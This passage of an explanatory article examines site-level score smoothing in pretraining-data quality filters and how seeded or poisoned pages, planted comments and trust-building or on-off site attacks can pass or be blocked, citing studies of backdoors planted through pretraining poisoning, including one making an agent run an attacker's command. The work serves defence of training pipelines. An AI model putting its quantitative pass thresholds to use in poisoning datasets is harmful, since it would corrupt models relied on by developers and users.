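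These correlations are lower than the reliability formula would suggest. With an ICC of 0.5, the average of three pages should correlate at about 0.8 with the average of seven others from the same site. The gap is probably because Ostendorff used a share rule, which is crude with so few pages. On the smaller set, at least nine in ten hosts had a median FineWeb-Edu score below 0.5, so many would have tied at or near zero. A mean score would probably predict better, but he doesn't report that comparison.

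This rough signal was enough to guide a crawler in simulation. Sampling three pages per host and then fetching the rest from the hosts whose samples scored highest collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth, though the advantage fell to 1.7 times as the budget grew. The 7.8 figure doesn't predict how much smoothing would help a quality filter. A crawler has to choose pages before seeing them, but a filter already has each page's own score, so what matters is how much the site's other pages add to it.

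Ostendorff warns that all these results come from pages Common Crawl chose to fetch, on hosts with enough pages to study. He does not think they establish that three pages are enough for any host. The minimum page count also skews the sample toward large hosts, so a site like the ten-page gardening one would seldom be in it.

### Pulling small sites toward the average

If a site has only two pages and both score well, part of its high average is probably luck. Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which moves each group's average toward the average of all groups, and moves it further when the group is small. For sites,

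shrunk site score = reliability × site mean + (1 − reliability) × mean of all sites

Suppose the mean score across all sites is 1.2, about what Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found for random web pages on the FineWeb-Edu scale, and the ICC is 0.5. The gardening site has ten pages and a mean of 3.5, so its reliability is 0.91 and its shrunk score is 3.29. A two-page site with the same mean would drop to 2.73, below the threshold of 3, while a hundred-page site would drop only to 3.48. Shrinkage adjusts scores gradually with page count, whereas a 25-page minimum would discard the score of a site with 24 pages and use the score of one with 25 unadjusted.

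*Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012) gives a real example from heart bypass operations at 31 New York hospitals. Its method moved the estimate for the hospital with the fewest patients (67) about 93% of the way to the state average, but moved the estimate for the one with the most (1,340) only 44% of the way. Three deaths among 67 patients are weak evidence of a bad hospital, even though the smallest hospital had looked far worse than average.

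Shrinkage became famous because of a theorem that Charles Stein proved in the 1950s and extended with Willard James in 1961. Suppose we have one noisy measurement of each of at least three quantities, with independent, normally distributed errors of equal size. James and Stein proved that shrinking all the measurements gives a lower expected total squared error than using them unchanged, whatever the true values are. In *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a chapter of a 2010 textbook, Bradley Efron illustrates this with 18 baseball players. Their batting averages from the first 45 attempts of the 1970 season predicted the rest of the season poorly, and moving them toward the group's average cut the total squared error by 72%. The general approach is called empirical Bayes, because the starting assumption about what a typical group looks like is estimated from the data.

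The choice of groups still takes judgement. Morris and Lysy point out that nobody would use butterfly counts or sports car sales to improve an estimate about hospitals, although the original theorem allows it. The groups should be exchangeable, which roughly means having no reason in advance to expect one to differ from another. English and non-English sites fail this test under Li and colleagues' classifier, so it would be better to shrink an English site's score toward the English average. The same applies to any other difference a developer knows about beforehand.

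### How far to pull a page toward its site

The ICC alone doesn't determine how much weight a page's own score should get. Pages on the same site get different scores both because some are better than others and because the classifier makes mistakes, and the ICC doesn't separate the two. Smoothing should remove the mistakes but keep the real differences. So even if half the variation lies between sites, a page's smoothed score shouldn't necessarily be half its own score and half its site's.

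Let "real" be the variance of the true differences between a site's pages, and "error" the variance of the scoring mistakes, and assume the two are unrelated. Consider a site with so many pages that its average is known almost exactly. If a page truly lies d from the site's average and the classifier's mistake is e, the page scores d + e from the average, and smoothing reduces this to w(d + e). The smoothed score is then wrong by

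w(d + e) − d = we − (1 − w)d

and its average squared error is

w² × error + (1 − w)² × real

The first term is the part of the classifier's mistakes that gets through, and the second is the damage from flattening real differences. The sum is smallest when

w = real / (real + error)

Psychologists have long used this formula to estimate a person's true ability from their test score and their group's average. *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* (Brennan, 2012) traces it to the statistician Truman Kelley.

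If the total variance is 1 and the ICC is 0.5, the variance within sites is 0.5. The table shows three ways this within-site variance could divide.

| Real differences | Scoring error | Best page weight | Squared error without smoothing | Squared error with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

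The same ICC can support opposite policies, depending on the scoring error. If the error is 0.1, a page should keep most of its own score, and smoothing achieves little. If it is 0.4, the site's score should get most of the weight, and smoothing removes four-fifths of the error. The pruning page scores 2.0 and its site's shrunk score is 3.29, so the page would fail with a smoothed score of 2.26 in the first case and pass with 3.03 in the second. A developer can't tell from Ostendorff's figures which case applies.

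Smoothing too much is riskier than smoothing too little. If the best weight is 0.8 and a developer uses 0.2, the squared error is 0.26, compared with 0.10 without smoothing. Using 0.8 when the best weight is 0.2 also gives an error of 0.26, but that is still better than the 0.40 without smoothing. Any weight between the best one and 1 improves on a weight of 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. When the best weight is 0.8, any weight below 0.6 makes the scores worse. A developer who doesn't know the scoring error should therefore smooth lightly.

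The formula also works for small sites if it uses the shrunk site score and the scores are roughly normally distributed. If a site's only page scores 3.5 and the site's reliability is 0.5, its shrunk score is 2.35. With w = 0.8, the page gets 2.8 + 0.47 = 3.27. The result is the same when calculated without a site score. Real variation makes up 0.9 of the total, so the page should keep 90% of its own score and take 10% from the web's average of 1.2, which gives 3.15 + 0.12 = 3.27. A good page on a new site therefore loses little if the classifier is accurate. With w = 0.2, this page would get 2.58 and fail.

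Brennan lists some drawbacks of estimating this way. The estimates are biased, since pages that are truly worse than the rest of their site tend to score too high and truly better ones too low. They also depend on the group used. A test-taker has a separate estimate for each group they belong to, just as a page gets one smoothed score from its host and another from its registered domain. Smoothing with one weight for the whole site doesn't change the order of pages within it, only which sites' pages pass the threshold.

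### Measuring the scoring error

People who rate the same page often disagree, which suggests that scoring error is not trivial. Human raters in *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), a project on filtering multilingual text, differed by at most one point on just over 60% of pages and by at most two on 86%. Li and colleagues had 16 AI students and professors judge 499 pages, with three people judging each page. Average agreement was 71%, and all three agreed on only 281 pages. These figures can't be used directly in the formula, because a classifier makes different mistakes from a person, but they cast doubt on the idea that each page has a single correct score.

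Medical laboratories have the same problem when a patient's results change from week to week. As *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation* explains, they split the variation into differences between people, real changes within a person, and error by the measuring instrument. They isolate the last part by measuring the same specimen more than once. *Evaluation of method performance for oxidative stress biomarkers in urine*, for instance, reports on seven samples from each person over 30 days. The formula for the error is

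error = Σ d² / 2n

where d is the difference between two measurements of one sample and n is the number of pairs. Subtracting the error from the total variance within a person leaves the real part.

A developer could do the same with pages. Suppose two scorings of four pages (far too few in practice) differ by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The squares add up to 1.2, and dividing by 8, twice the number of pages, gives an error variance of 0.15. If the total variance within sites is 0.5, the real variance is 0.35 and w = 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. If the two scorings are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the developer can instead use the correlation between them among pages of the same site as the page weight.

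A truly independent second scoring is hard to get, because running the same classifier again on the same text normally gives the same number. A developer could train a second classifier on ratings of different pages, or have a different language model supply the ratings. A developer could also score separate passages, since the FineWeb-Edu classifier takes only 512 tokens at a time, though passages on the same page may really differ in quality. The two scorings must also measure the same thing. Li and colleagues' classifier and Nvidia's would be a bad pair, because much of their disagreement comes from different definitions of quality and would be mistaken for error.

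The opposite problem is error that both scorings share. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed that three classifiers all gave higher scores to pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia. If both scorings overrate a page for its style, the difference between them is zero and the mistake is counted as real quality. This makes the estimated error too low and the page weight too high, which is the less harmful direction. If a whole site has the misleading style, averaging more of its pages doesn't help, because the site score contains the same mistake.

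A developer who has two comparable scorings can average them. If w is 0.5 for one score, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.67 for the average of two, and if w is 0.2, it gives 0.33. More accurate page scores need less correction from the site, so spending on a better classifier partly substitutes for pooling. Using one weight for all sites is also a compromise, and a developer could instead vary it according to each site's spread.

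### Unusual pages

Both the James–Stein theorem and the page-weight formula minimise average error, but they can make individual estimates worse. Efron simulated ten quantities, nine fairly close together and one far from the rest. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of the nine, but the outlier's error rose from 1.08 to 2.04. Among the baseball players, shrinkage underestimated Roberto Clemente because he really was exceptional. He hit .400 at the start of the season and .346 for the rest of it, compared with a prediction of .294.

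One remedy is to limit how far shrinkage can move any single estimate. With a cap of one standard deviation of the measurement error, Clemente's prediction becomes .334, and Efron reports that the cap loses only about 10% of the overall benefit in this example. A filter could stop a site's reputation from moving any page by more than, say, half a point, so the pruning page could reach at most 2.5.

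Clemente wasn't trying to exploit the formula, and most of the people who wrote the pages in Ostendorff's sample had no interest in training data. A few hundred planted pages among three million would barely change the ICC. When scoring errors are accidental, a low score on a good site is often an error, and raising it is sensible. But someone who plants a page chooses both the site and how the page differs from its neighbours, so the low score may have been correct.

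## Smoothing and the isolated seeded page

Suppose someone gets four seeded pages onto a website they don't run, perhaps as guest articles or forum threads, and the site's other 196 pages are honest. Smoothing deals with the seeded pages on some sites, but it can help the seeder on a site with a good reputation. Four pages are too few to change the site's reputation, which then counts for more than anything the seeder wrote.

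### The dilution argument

In full, the argument goes like this:

1. A seeder can place only a few pages on a site that someone else runs.
2. A few pages hardly change the score of a large site.
3. Smoothing moves every page's score toward the site's score.
4. The seeded pages therefore lose the advantage that their own scores gave them, and fewer of them pass the filter.
5. With fewer seeded pages in its training data, the model learns less from them.

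Moderation makes the opening claim plausible for many sites, though one person can start many threads on an open forum. The claim about site scores holds because a few pages barely change a large site's mean score and usually change its median even less.

The idea that smoothing takes away seeded pages' advantage assumes that they score better than their neighbours. If they score worse, smoothing helps them.

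"Dilution" can therefore mean two things. Honest pages dilute the effect of seeded pages on the site score, so a few seeded pages can't ruin the site's standing for everyone who publishes honestly there. The site score also dilutes each seeded page's own score, which can help or hurt the page.

### Four cases

In this example, page scores range from 0 to 1, with T = 0.5 and w = 0.3. The site score is the mean score of all 200 pages, including the four seeded ones.

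| Ordinary pages | Seeded pages | Site mean | Seeded pages after smoothing | Result with page scores alone | Result with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.312 | 0.488 | Kept | Dropped |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.788 | 0.612 | Dropped | Kept |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.800 | Kept | Kept |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.298 | 0.269 | Dropped | Dropped |

The dilution argument applies to polished pages seeded on a poor site. The four pages raise the site's mean from 0.3 to 0.312, and each then gets 0.27 + 0.218 = 0.488, just below the threshold. Any page weight above about 0.32 would let them through. But an honest page that scores 0.9 on this site fails in the same way. Such pages are not rare, since about half of the variation in page scores is between pages of the same site, going by the figures in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*.

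Smoothing has the opposite effect on poor seeded pages on a good site. The classifier correctly gives them 0.2, but smoothing raises this to 0.06 + 0.552 = 0.612, which is above the 0.5 threshold. They pass at any page weight w below about 0.49. With w = 0.3, even a page that scores 0 passes if the site's mean is above 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. If w is above 0.5, a page that scores 0 fails whatever the site's mean.

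On a good site, these seeded pages also pass only if they make up less than about 29% of the site. If the same four are on a site with only six honest pages, the mean falls to 0.56, which lowers their smoothed score to 0.452, and they fail.

When seeded pages score the same as the rest of a good site, smoothing doesn't change their scores. Poor pages on a poor site fail the filter with or without smoothing.

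This pattern holds for other numbers too, because a smoothed score always lies between the page score and the site score. If the site score is above T, smoothing can let in pages that would have failed on their own, but it can't remove pages that would have passed. If the site score is below T, smoothing can only remove pages. It can therefore remove an isolated seeded page only on a site that scores below T. On a good site, dilution preserves the site's reputation (the honest pages in the second case still get 0.792), but it doesn't by itself remove the seeded page.

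### How seeded pages score

Whether smoothing helps in practice depends on how a classifier scores seeded pages. The evidence is mixed, mostly because people have studied very different kinds of seeded text.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) wanted to help dataset owners detect whether someone had trained a model on their data. They taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text. An optimisation method chose the words of each planted sample so that training on the samples would change the model in nearly the same way as training on the secret prompt and response. The samples look like scrambled word fragments, and an Nvidia quality classifier rated all of them low quality.

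A filter that uses page scores alone would probably remove text like this. Smoothing could restore it if it were on a good site, as in the second case above. Bouaziz and colleagues also suggest filtering by perplexity, and report an average perplexity of 8.6 for their samples. But they give no figure for ordinary text under the same model, so it isn't clear that a perplexity filter would distinguish the samples from ordinary text. They did not try to disguise the samples and leave that to future work.

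Fluent seeded text scores much better. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied Poison Fountain, a service that supplies website owners with faulty text and code to feed to AI companies' crawlers. A manual check of 158 of its text documents found that 70% contained at least one defect, such as an invented fact or broken logic. Even so, the text's average FineWeb-Edu score was 1.21, slightly higher than the 1.14 for a sample of FineWeb. The classifier by Li and colleagues put 42.6% of the text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from an unfiltered crawl. The text's median perplexity was also better, at 31 compared with 42 for FineWeb.

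A site owner has to choose to serve this text, so it isn't an example of a few pages planted on someone else's site. But it shows that deliberately wrong text can score at least as well as the average web page. Smoothing might catch such pages on a poor site.

However, a page "as good as the average web page" scores well below the threshold of a strict filter. The FineWeb-Edu threshold is 3, so a typical page from Poison Fountain would fail on its own score. On an excellent site that averages 4.0, smoothing with w = 0.3 would raise that score to 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 4.0 = 3.16, and the page would pass. A filter that rejects nine-tenths of pages will reject most seeded pages on their own scores, and smoothing on a good site can only raise those scores. Smoothing can therefore do harm even when the seeded page isn't gibberish.

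Complete pipelines also vary widely in how much text they keep. Zhang and colleagues reproduced three of them and ran the text through each. The FineWeb pipeline kept 13.0%, and the one by Li and colleagues kept 0.1%. The pipeline for C4, an older dataset filtered with simple rules, kept 50.8%. On the unfiltered crawl, which was mostly not in English, FineWeb kept 8.7%, C4 kept 15.3%, and Li and colleagues' pipeline kept 0.2%. Most of the removals came from a single rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter. That rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often, so it was triggered by the format rather than the errors.

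Zhang and colleagues also tested three attacks from earlier research, comparing each poisoned text with its clean original. Survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and the poisoned version sometimes had the higher rate. In one attack, which adds a rare word to film reviews, only a perplexity filter reacted, and none of the three text pipelines uses that filter.

These survival rates come from reproduced pipelines, but there is one small check against a released dataset. Nepenthes is a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Zhang and colleagues found 36 pages from one such maze in two Common Crawl snapshots. Their reproduction of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of archived maze pages, so about one of the 36 should survive. They found one when they searched the matching part of the released FineWeb dataset, which contains more than 443 million documents.

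### Seeded passages inside good pages

A seeder may not need a whole page, since comments under other people's articles also end up in crawls. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They simulated the planting on stored pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, replacing the real comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and then ran the pages through the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

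They broke the estimate into three parts:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is in the extracted text) × P(page passes the filters)

Of 181,857 pages scanned, 3.4% had comments. The planted comment survived text extraction 71.9% of the time. Format rules then kept 28.8% of the remaining pages, the English filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Together, the three filters kept 5.5% of the pages that reached them. Overall, about 0.13% of crawled pages, or 13 in 10,000, would carry the planted text into the training set, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

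With the original comments in place, 7.2% of pages passed the filters, which was not a statistically significant difference from the 5.5% that passed with planted comments. This suggests that the filters' decisions depended mostly on the article and not the comment, though it doesn't prove that the planted text has no effect. Graf and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly revise planted comments using feedback from the filters. Survival didn't improve significantly, as one would expect if the rest of the page decides the outcome.

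The estimate could be too high. It treats every page with comments as open to planting, but in a separate count, only 23% of pages with comment systems allowed posting without an account. If planting worked only on those pages, and they were otherwise typical, the rate would be about 0.03%. Graf and colleagues also note that they couldn't see server-side protections such as bot detection. They tested only one pipeline, which matters because survival varied widely in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

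Smoothing makes almost no difference for a planted comment, because the rest of the page has already diluted the comment's effect on the page score. Suppose a 1,000-word article scores 0.8 and a 37.5-word comment would score 0.2 on its own. If the classifier simply averaged over words, the page would score 0.778. On a site that averages 0.8, smoothing would raise this to 0.793. The page passes comfortably either way, and it probably should, since nearly all of it is a good article. If a developer scores only the start of each page to save computing time, a comment at the bottom of a long article may not affect the score.

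One remedy is to judge smaller pieces of text. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software could remove comments or filter them separately. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing snapshots to find text added after the original article. Removing comments would discard forum replies, which are often the most useful part of a forum. Scoring comments separately is hard because 40 words give a classifier little evidence. Smoothing each comment's score toward its page's score would reduce the noise, but it would bring back the same problem on a smaller scale.

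### How many seeded documents are left

Even where smoothing removes seeded pages, it helps only if few enough remain. In the main experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to implant a backdoor and 250 were enough. Suppose smoothing removes three-quarters of the seeded pages that would pass a filter using page scores alone. If 400 would have passed, 100 remain and the attack probably fails. If 4,000 would have passed, 1,000 remain, which is four times the 250 that were enough in the experiments.

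Such numbers don't transfer easily from one kind of seeding to another. The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged nearly 1,700 tokens each, while a planted comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 to work out how many pages someone would have to target, which is about 190,000 at a survival rate of 0.13%. But 250 comments contain only about 3% as much text as 250 of those documents, so the number of pages needed could be much higher.

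Adding clean text is a poor substitute for removing seeded text. Bouaziz and colleagues increased the training data from 5 billion to 20 billion tokens while keeping the amount of seeded text fixed. The share of the secret response that appeared among the model's top 20 predictions fell only from 25% to 20%, though they tested just one secret.

Clean text can sometimes even strengthen the effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists made for other users without the German instruction, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts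 that mentioned Michael.

The proposed explanation is that the planted lists alone don't establish whether the trait goes with the name or with the task, and the clean lists show that it goes with the name. This may matter less in pretraining, which always includes plenty of clean text. A minimum number of planted examples was also still necessary. But a developer who trains a small model only on suspicious pages and sees no effect shouldn't conclude that the pages are harmless.

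Reducing the amount of seeded text can help a lot without solving the problem. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, a model with 4 billion parameters ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of test prompts. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, this fell to 1.4%. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly every planted document. That seems right if the risk must be zero, but a fall from 20.0% to 1.4% is still worth having. The exact numbers are unreliable, because both come from single training runs and the rate was only 0.8% at 0.01%, a larger share of planted text than 0.0005%.

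The relationship is much flatter for preferences between companies. Graf and colleagues tested how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, over a model of the same size trained without planted text.

| Planted share of training text | 65 million parameters | Same, after instruction tuning | 1.3 billion parameters | Same, after instruction tuning |
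|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

In the larger model, cutting the planted share from 0.1% to 0.01% changed almost nothing before instruction tuning, and a hundredfold cut still left more than half of the effect. Smoothing that removed half of the seeded pages at these levels would therefore make no noticeable difference. Instruction tuning reduced the effect far more than the hundredfold cut did. The two or three points that remained after tuning could easily be noise, since there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies. When the planted text had no question and answer labels, which makes it look more like a natural comment, the largest model kept no measurable bias after tuning. However, the models were small, and the backdoor studied by Hu and colleagues survived post-training,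 so it would be unwise to rely on later training to remove every planted effect.

Some developers use scores to decide how often to repeat a page as well as whether to keep it. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes sorting web pages by topic and then into 20 quality tiers within each topic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes the same general approach and sets a repeat rate for each tier. In such a pipeline, smoothing changes how many times the model trains on a seeded page. If smoothing moves 200 seeded pages from a tier that the developer includes four times to one included only once, their appearances fall from 800 to 200. Repeats can matter, since Bouaziz and colleagues relied on inserting their samples more than once. But smoothing would move a low-scoring seeded page on a good site up the tiers, and the model would train on it more often than it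 would with page scores alone.

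## Sites that earn trust before publishing seeded text

A seeder with four pages on someone else's site can't do much to its reputation. A seeder who owns the site can, and could publish nothing but good pages for a year before adding seeded ones. This is a trust-building attack, and it depends on four premises:

1. A site's score depends on the pages it already has.
2. The seeder controls those pages.
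3. Smoothing passes the site's score on to new pages.
4. The site's score falls too slowly to stop the seeded pages.

A site's existing pages determine its score, whether the developer uses a mean, a median, a share or a count. An attacker could realistically control those pages, since anyone can register a domain or buy an old one with a good record. The page weight, w, determines how much of the site's reputation reaches a new page. Whether the score then falls too slowly to keep out seeded text depends on the specific numbers.

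### How many seeded pages a good record can carry

Suppose a site has n good pages that score b and k seeded pages that score s, with s below the threshold T and b above it. Its mean score is (nb + ks) / (n + k). This stays at or above T as long as

k ≤ n(b − T) / (T − s)

If a site has n = 1,000 ordinary pages with a mean score of b = 0.8, the threshold is T = 0.5, and seeded pages score s = 0.2, the site can add up to 1,000 × 0.3/0.3 = 1,000 seeded pages before its mean falls below the threshold. Seeded pages would then make up half of the site.

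However, a site score above T is enough to admit a seeded page only at w = 0. At any other weight, the page's own low score counts against it. If the smoothed score has to reach T, the limit becomes

k ≤ n(b − T − w(b − s)) / (T − s)

| Page weight (w) | Seeded pages that can pass alongside 1,000 good ones |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 800 |
| 0.2 | 600 |
| 0.3 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

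The fourth premise is true for a heavily smoothed filter and false for a lightly smoothed one. At w = 0.5, the seeded pages fail no matter how many good pages the site has. At w = 0.3, 400 seeded pages pass, which is more than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to implant a backdoor. One more would lower the mean enough to make them all fail, although in practice page scores vary, so the change would be more gradual.

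The choice of site score also affects how many seeded pages pass, and here the median admits more than twice as many as the mean. With 999 seeded pages, the site's median is still 0.8, so at w = 0.3 every seeded page gets 0.06 + 0.56 = 0.62 and passes. Requiring 90% of a site's pages to score above T before trusting the site would allow 111 seeded pages, but it would also reject the retired teacher's gardening site, where only 80% did.

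### Seeded text that would pass anyway

If the seeded pages themselves score above T, the seeder can add any number of them without pulling the site's mean below T, because an average of scores above T is also above T. A filter that used page scores alone would admit all of these pages too, so the seeder gains nothing by building trust first. Smoothing adds risk only for seeded text that would fail on its own score.

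Seeded pages that score just below the threshold benefit most from a site's reputation. With w = 0.3, a site with 1,000 good pages can get up to 120 seeded pages through the filter if they score 0, 400 if they score 0.2 and 3,900 if they score 0.45. But a page that scores 0.45 needs only a small increase to pass on its own. Rewriting it in the style of Wikipedia, which raised scores in the experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, might be easier than running a website for a year to build its reputation.

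The attack therefore makes most sense for text that the seeder can't polish without defeating its purpose. The scrambled fragments that Bouaziz and colleagues planted might be an example, but the lower a text scores, the less of it a site can carry.

### Reputation systems that assume constant behaviour

Online marketplaces have long faced this problem. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly by praising each other and partly by making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

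Jøsang and Ismail proposed a rating based on how many good and bad reports a person has received:

expected share of good behaviour = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Someone with seven good reports and one bad one gets (7 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.8. The added 1 and 2 give a newcomer a neutral rating of 0.5 and prevent a single good report from producing a perfect score. A developer could apply the formula to a site by counting each page above T as good and each page below it as bad. This would be a share rule with a little shrinkage toward 0.5.

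The formula comes from the beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. ElSalamouny (2009) points out that models of this kind assume each participant has a fixed probability of behaving well, which isn't true of a site that behaves well to earn trust and then publishes seeded text.

In an example from the 2002 paper, a seller receives 25 good reports and then 25 bad ones. The seller's rating rises to 26/27 = 0.96 after the good reports, then falls to 26/52 = 0.5 after the bad ones, which is the same rating a newcomer has.

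Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Before adding each new report, the system multiplies the old totals of good and bad reports by λ, so λ = 1 keeps every report at full weight and λ = 0 keeps only the latest. With λ = 0.9, the seller's rating drops below 0.5 after seven bad reports instead of 26. However, even a spotless record then can't raise the rating above 0.92, because the discounting limits how large the total of good reports can grow.

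### Forgetting old pages

A developer could update site scores in a similar way after each crawl:

new site score = λ × old site score + (1 − λ) × mean score of the new pages

Suppose a site's score is 0.8 and from now on all its new pages are seeded and score 0.2. If the developer keeps a fraction λ of the old score at each crawl, the site's score after m crawls is 0.2 + 0.6 × λ^m, which falls below 0.5 once λ^m is less than a half. This takes seven crawls if λ is 0.9 and two if λ is 0.7.

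A score that responds faster uses far less evidence. One that keeps 90% of its previous value at each crawl is about as steady as a plain average of 19 crawls, while one that keeps 70% is as steady as an average of fewer than six. For example, an honest site might publish five new pages per crawl, with page scores that average 0.6 and have a standard deviation of 0.25. The table gives the chance that bad luck alone has put this site's score below 0.5 at any given time, assuming the errors are roughly normal.

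| Old score kept per crawl | Crawls until a site that turns bad falls below T | Crawls in which its seeded pages pass at w = 0.3 | Chance that the honest site is below T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 3 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 70% | 2 | 0 | 1 in 60 |

Out of a million honest sites like this one, about 17,000 would be below the threshold at any given time with the faster setting, compared with about 50 with the slower setting.

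The third column assumes that the developer updates the site score before judging the new pages. At 70%, the first seeded batch lowers the site score to 0.62, and each seeded page then gets 0.06 + 0.434 = 0.494 and just fails. If the developer judged the batch by the old score of 0.8, all of it would pass. Unlike a plain mean over all pages, this kind of update counts each crawl equally, so ten thousand seeded pages in one crawl lower the site's score no more than ten would.

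Forgetting does not help when a site steadily mixes good and seeded pages. If half of the new pages are good and half are seeded, every batch averages 0.5 and the site score never falls below T. At w = 0.3, seeded pages keep passing as long as they make up less than about 29% of each batch.

Forgetting old scores also lets a site recover its reputation. A site whose score has fallen to 0.2 can return to good pages and be above 0.5 after seven crawls at the slower setting, or two at the faster one. It could then start seeding again. Security researchers call this switching between good and bad behaviour an on-off attack. Sun, Han and colleagues (2006), in *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks*, studied attacks on trust ratings in ad hoc networks, where devices pass messages along for each other. In simulations, their defences increased the amount of data that got through and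 detected misbehaving devices.

### Penalising falls more than rewarding rises

One defence against on-off attacks is to let trust fall faster than it rises. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard*, a 2005 paper on peer-to-peer networks, describe participants who alternate between "building and milking reputation". Their trust value combines three parts:

trust = α × recent score + β × past average + γ × (recent score − past average)

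The weight γ is larger when the recent score is below the past average than when it is above. One simulation by Srivatsa and colleagues used α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, with γ = 0.05 for rises and 0.2 for falls. With these weights, a site that has averaged 0.8 and whose new pages average 0.2 gets 0.04 + 0.64 − 0.12 = 0.56, a drop of 0.24. A site that improves from 0.2 to 0.8 gets 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.35, a rise of 0.15. They recommend a stronger penalty for falls, with γ larger than β. At γ = 1, the first site would drop to 0.08.

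Srivatsa and colleagues measured an attacker's effort as the average gap between how well a participant behaves and how much trust it receives. Good behaviour that hasn't yet earned trust adds to the effort, and trust the participant no longer deserves reduces it. For attackers who switched every 10 time units, a memory of 15 units required about three times as much effort as a memory of 10, and nearly five times as much as a memory of 5. With a simple rating that ignored history, the effort was close to zero. They also note that an attacker who knew the length of the memory would do best to switch at the same interval.

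Harsh penalties affect honest sources too. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) simulates a filter for AI assistants that look up documents while answering. The filter keeps a beta rating for each source, in which evidence of poisoned documents fades more slowly than evidence of good ones. It trusts a source as long as the source looks better than a base rate, the expected proportion of poisoned documents.

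At a base rate of 34%, a source with the best possible record could supply 19 poisoned documents before losing its trusted status. At a base rate of 5%, it could supply only 3. If good and bad evidence faded equally fast, a source that mixed good and poisoned documents could stay trusted with up to 34% poisoned documents at the higher base rate and 5% at the lower one. Making bad evidence fade more slowly cut these limits to 11.5% and 1.3%.

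But Kumar and Sahaym point out that an honest source loses its trusted status at the same limits if reviewers wrongly mark its documents as poisoned. Reviewers who check documents carefully might keep their error rate below 1.3%, but a page classifier almost certainly can't, and a page filter has only the classifier's scores. A developer who copied these settings would probably punish far more honest sites than dishonest ones.

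### Rescoring the archive before training

A developer assembling training data can collect pages for years and score each site from the whole archive before deciding which pages to keep, because the pages don't affect a model until training starts. An eBay buyer, by contrast, has to decide before finding out what the seller will do next.

Suppose a site publishes 1,000 good pages and then 2,000 seeded ones, with the same scores as before. Its mean over the whole archive is 0.4. At w = 0.3, all the seeded pages get 0.34 and fail, including the earliest ones, which would have passed if the developer had judged them as they appeared. The good pages get 0.52 and still pass. A plain mean depends on the proportion of seeded pages in the final archive, not on the order of publication.

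This works well against a seeder who carries on for a long time, but badly if the site starts publishing seeded text shortly before the last crawl, because the archive then contains years of good pages and only a few hundred seeded ones. A developer could score each period separately, so that the scores of a site's newest pages depend on one another and not on its history. In the example, a batch of only seeded pages would have a site score of 0.2 and would fail at any page weight. The drawback is that each period has fewer pages, and a small site may publish only one or two between crawls.

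Deduplicating each snapshot separately, as in FineWeb, leaves copies across snapshots that can distort site scores. If a crawler captured the same 1,000 good pages in ten snapshots, the site score would count them as 10,000, and at w = 0.3 the limit on newly added seeded pages would rise from 400 to 4,000. Developers should therefore count each distinct page once when they calculate site scores, even if they keep the copies for training.

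A marketplace like eBay can suspend a dishonest seller to prevent further fraud. A developer who discovers a seeded site after training can exclude it from the next model's data, but the current model has already learned from it, and removing what a model learned from particular pages is difficult. Further training removes some planted effects but not others. Retraining from scratch would be more reliable, but very expensive for a large model. Developers therefore have a good reason to spend time on rescoring before training.

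### What the attack costs

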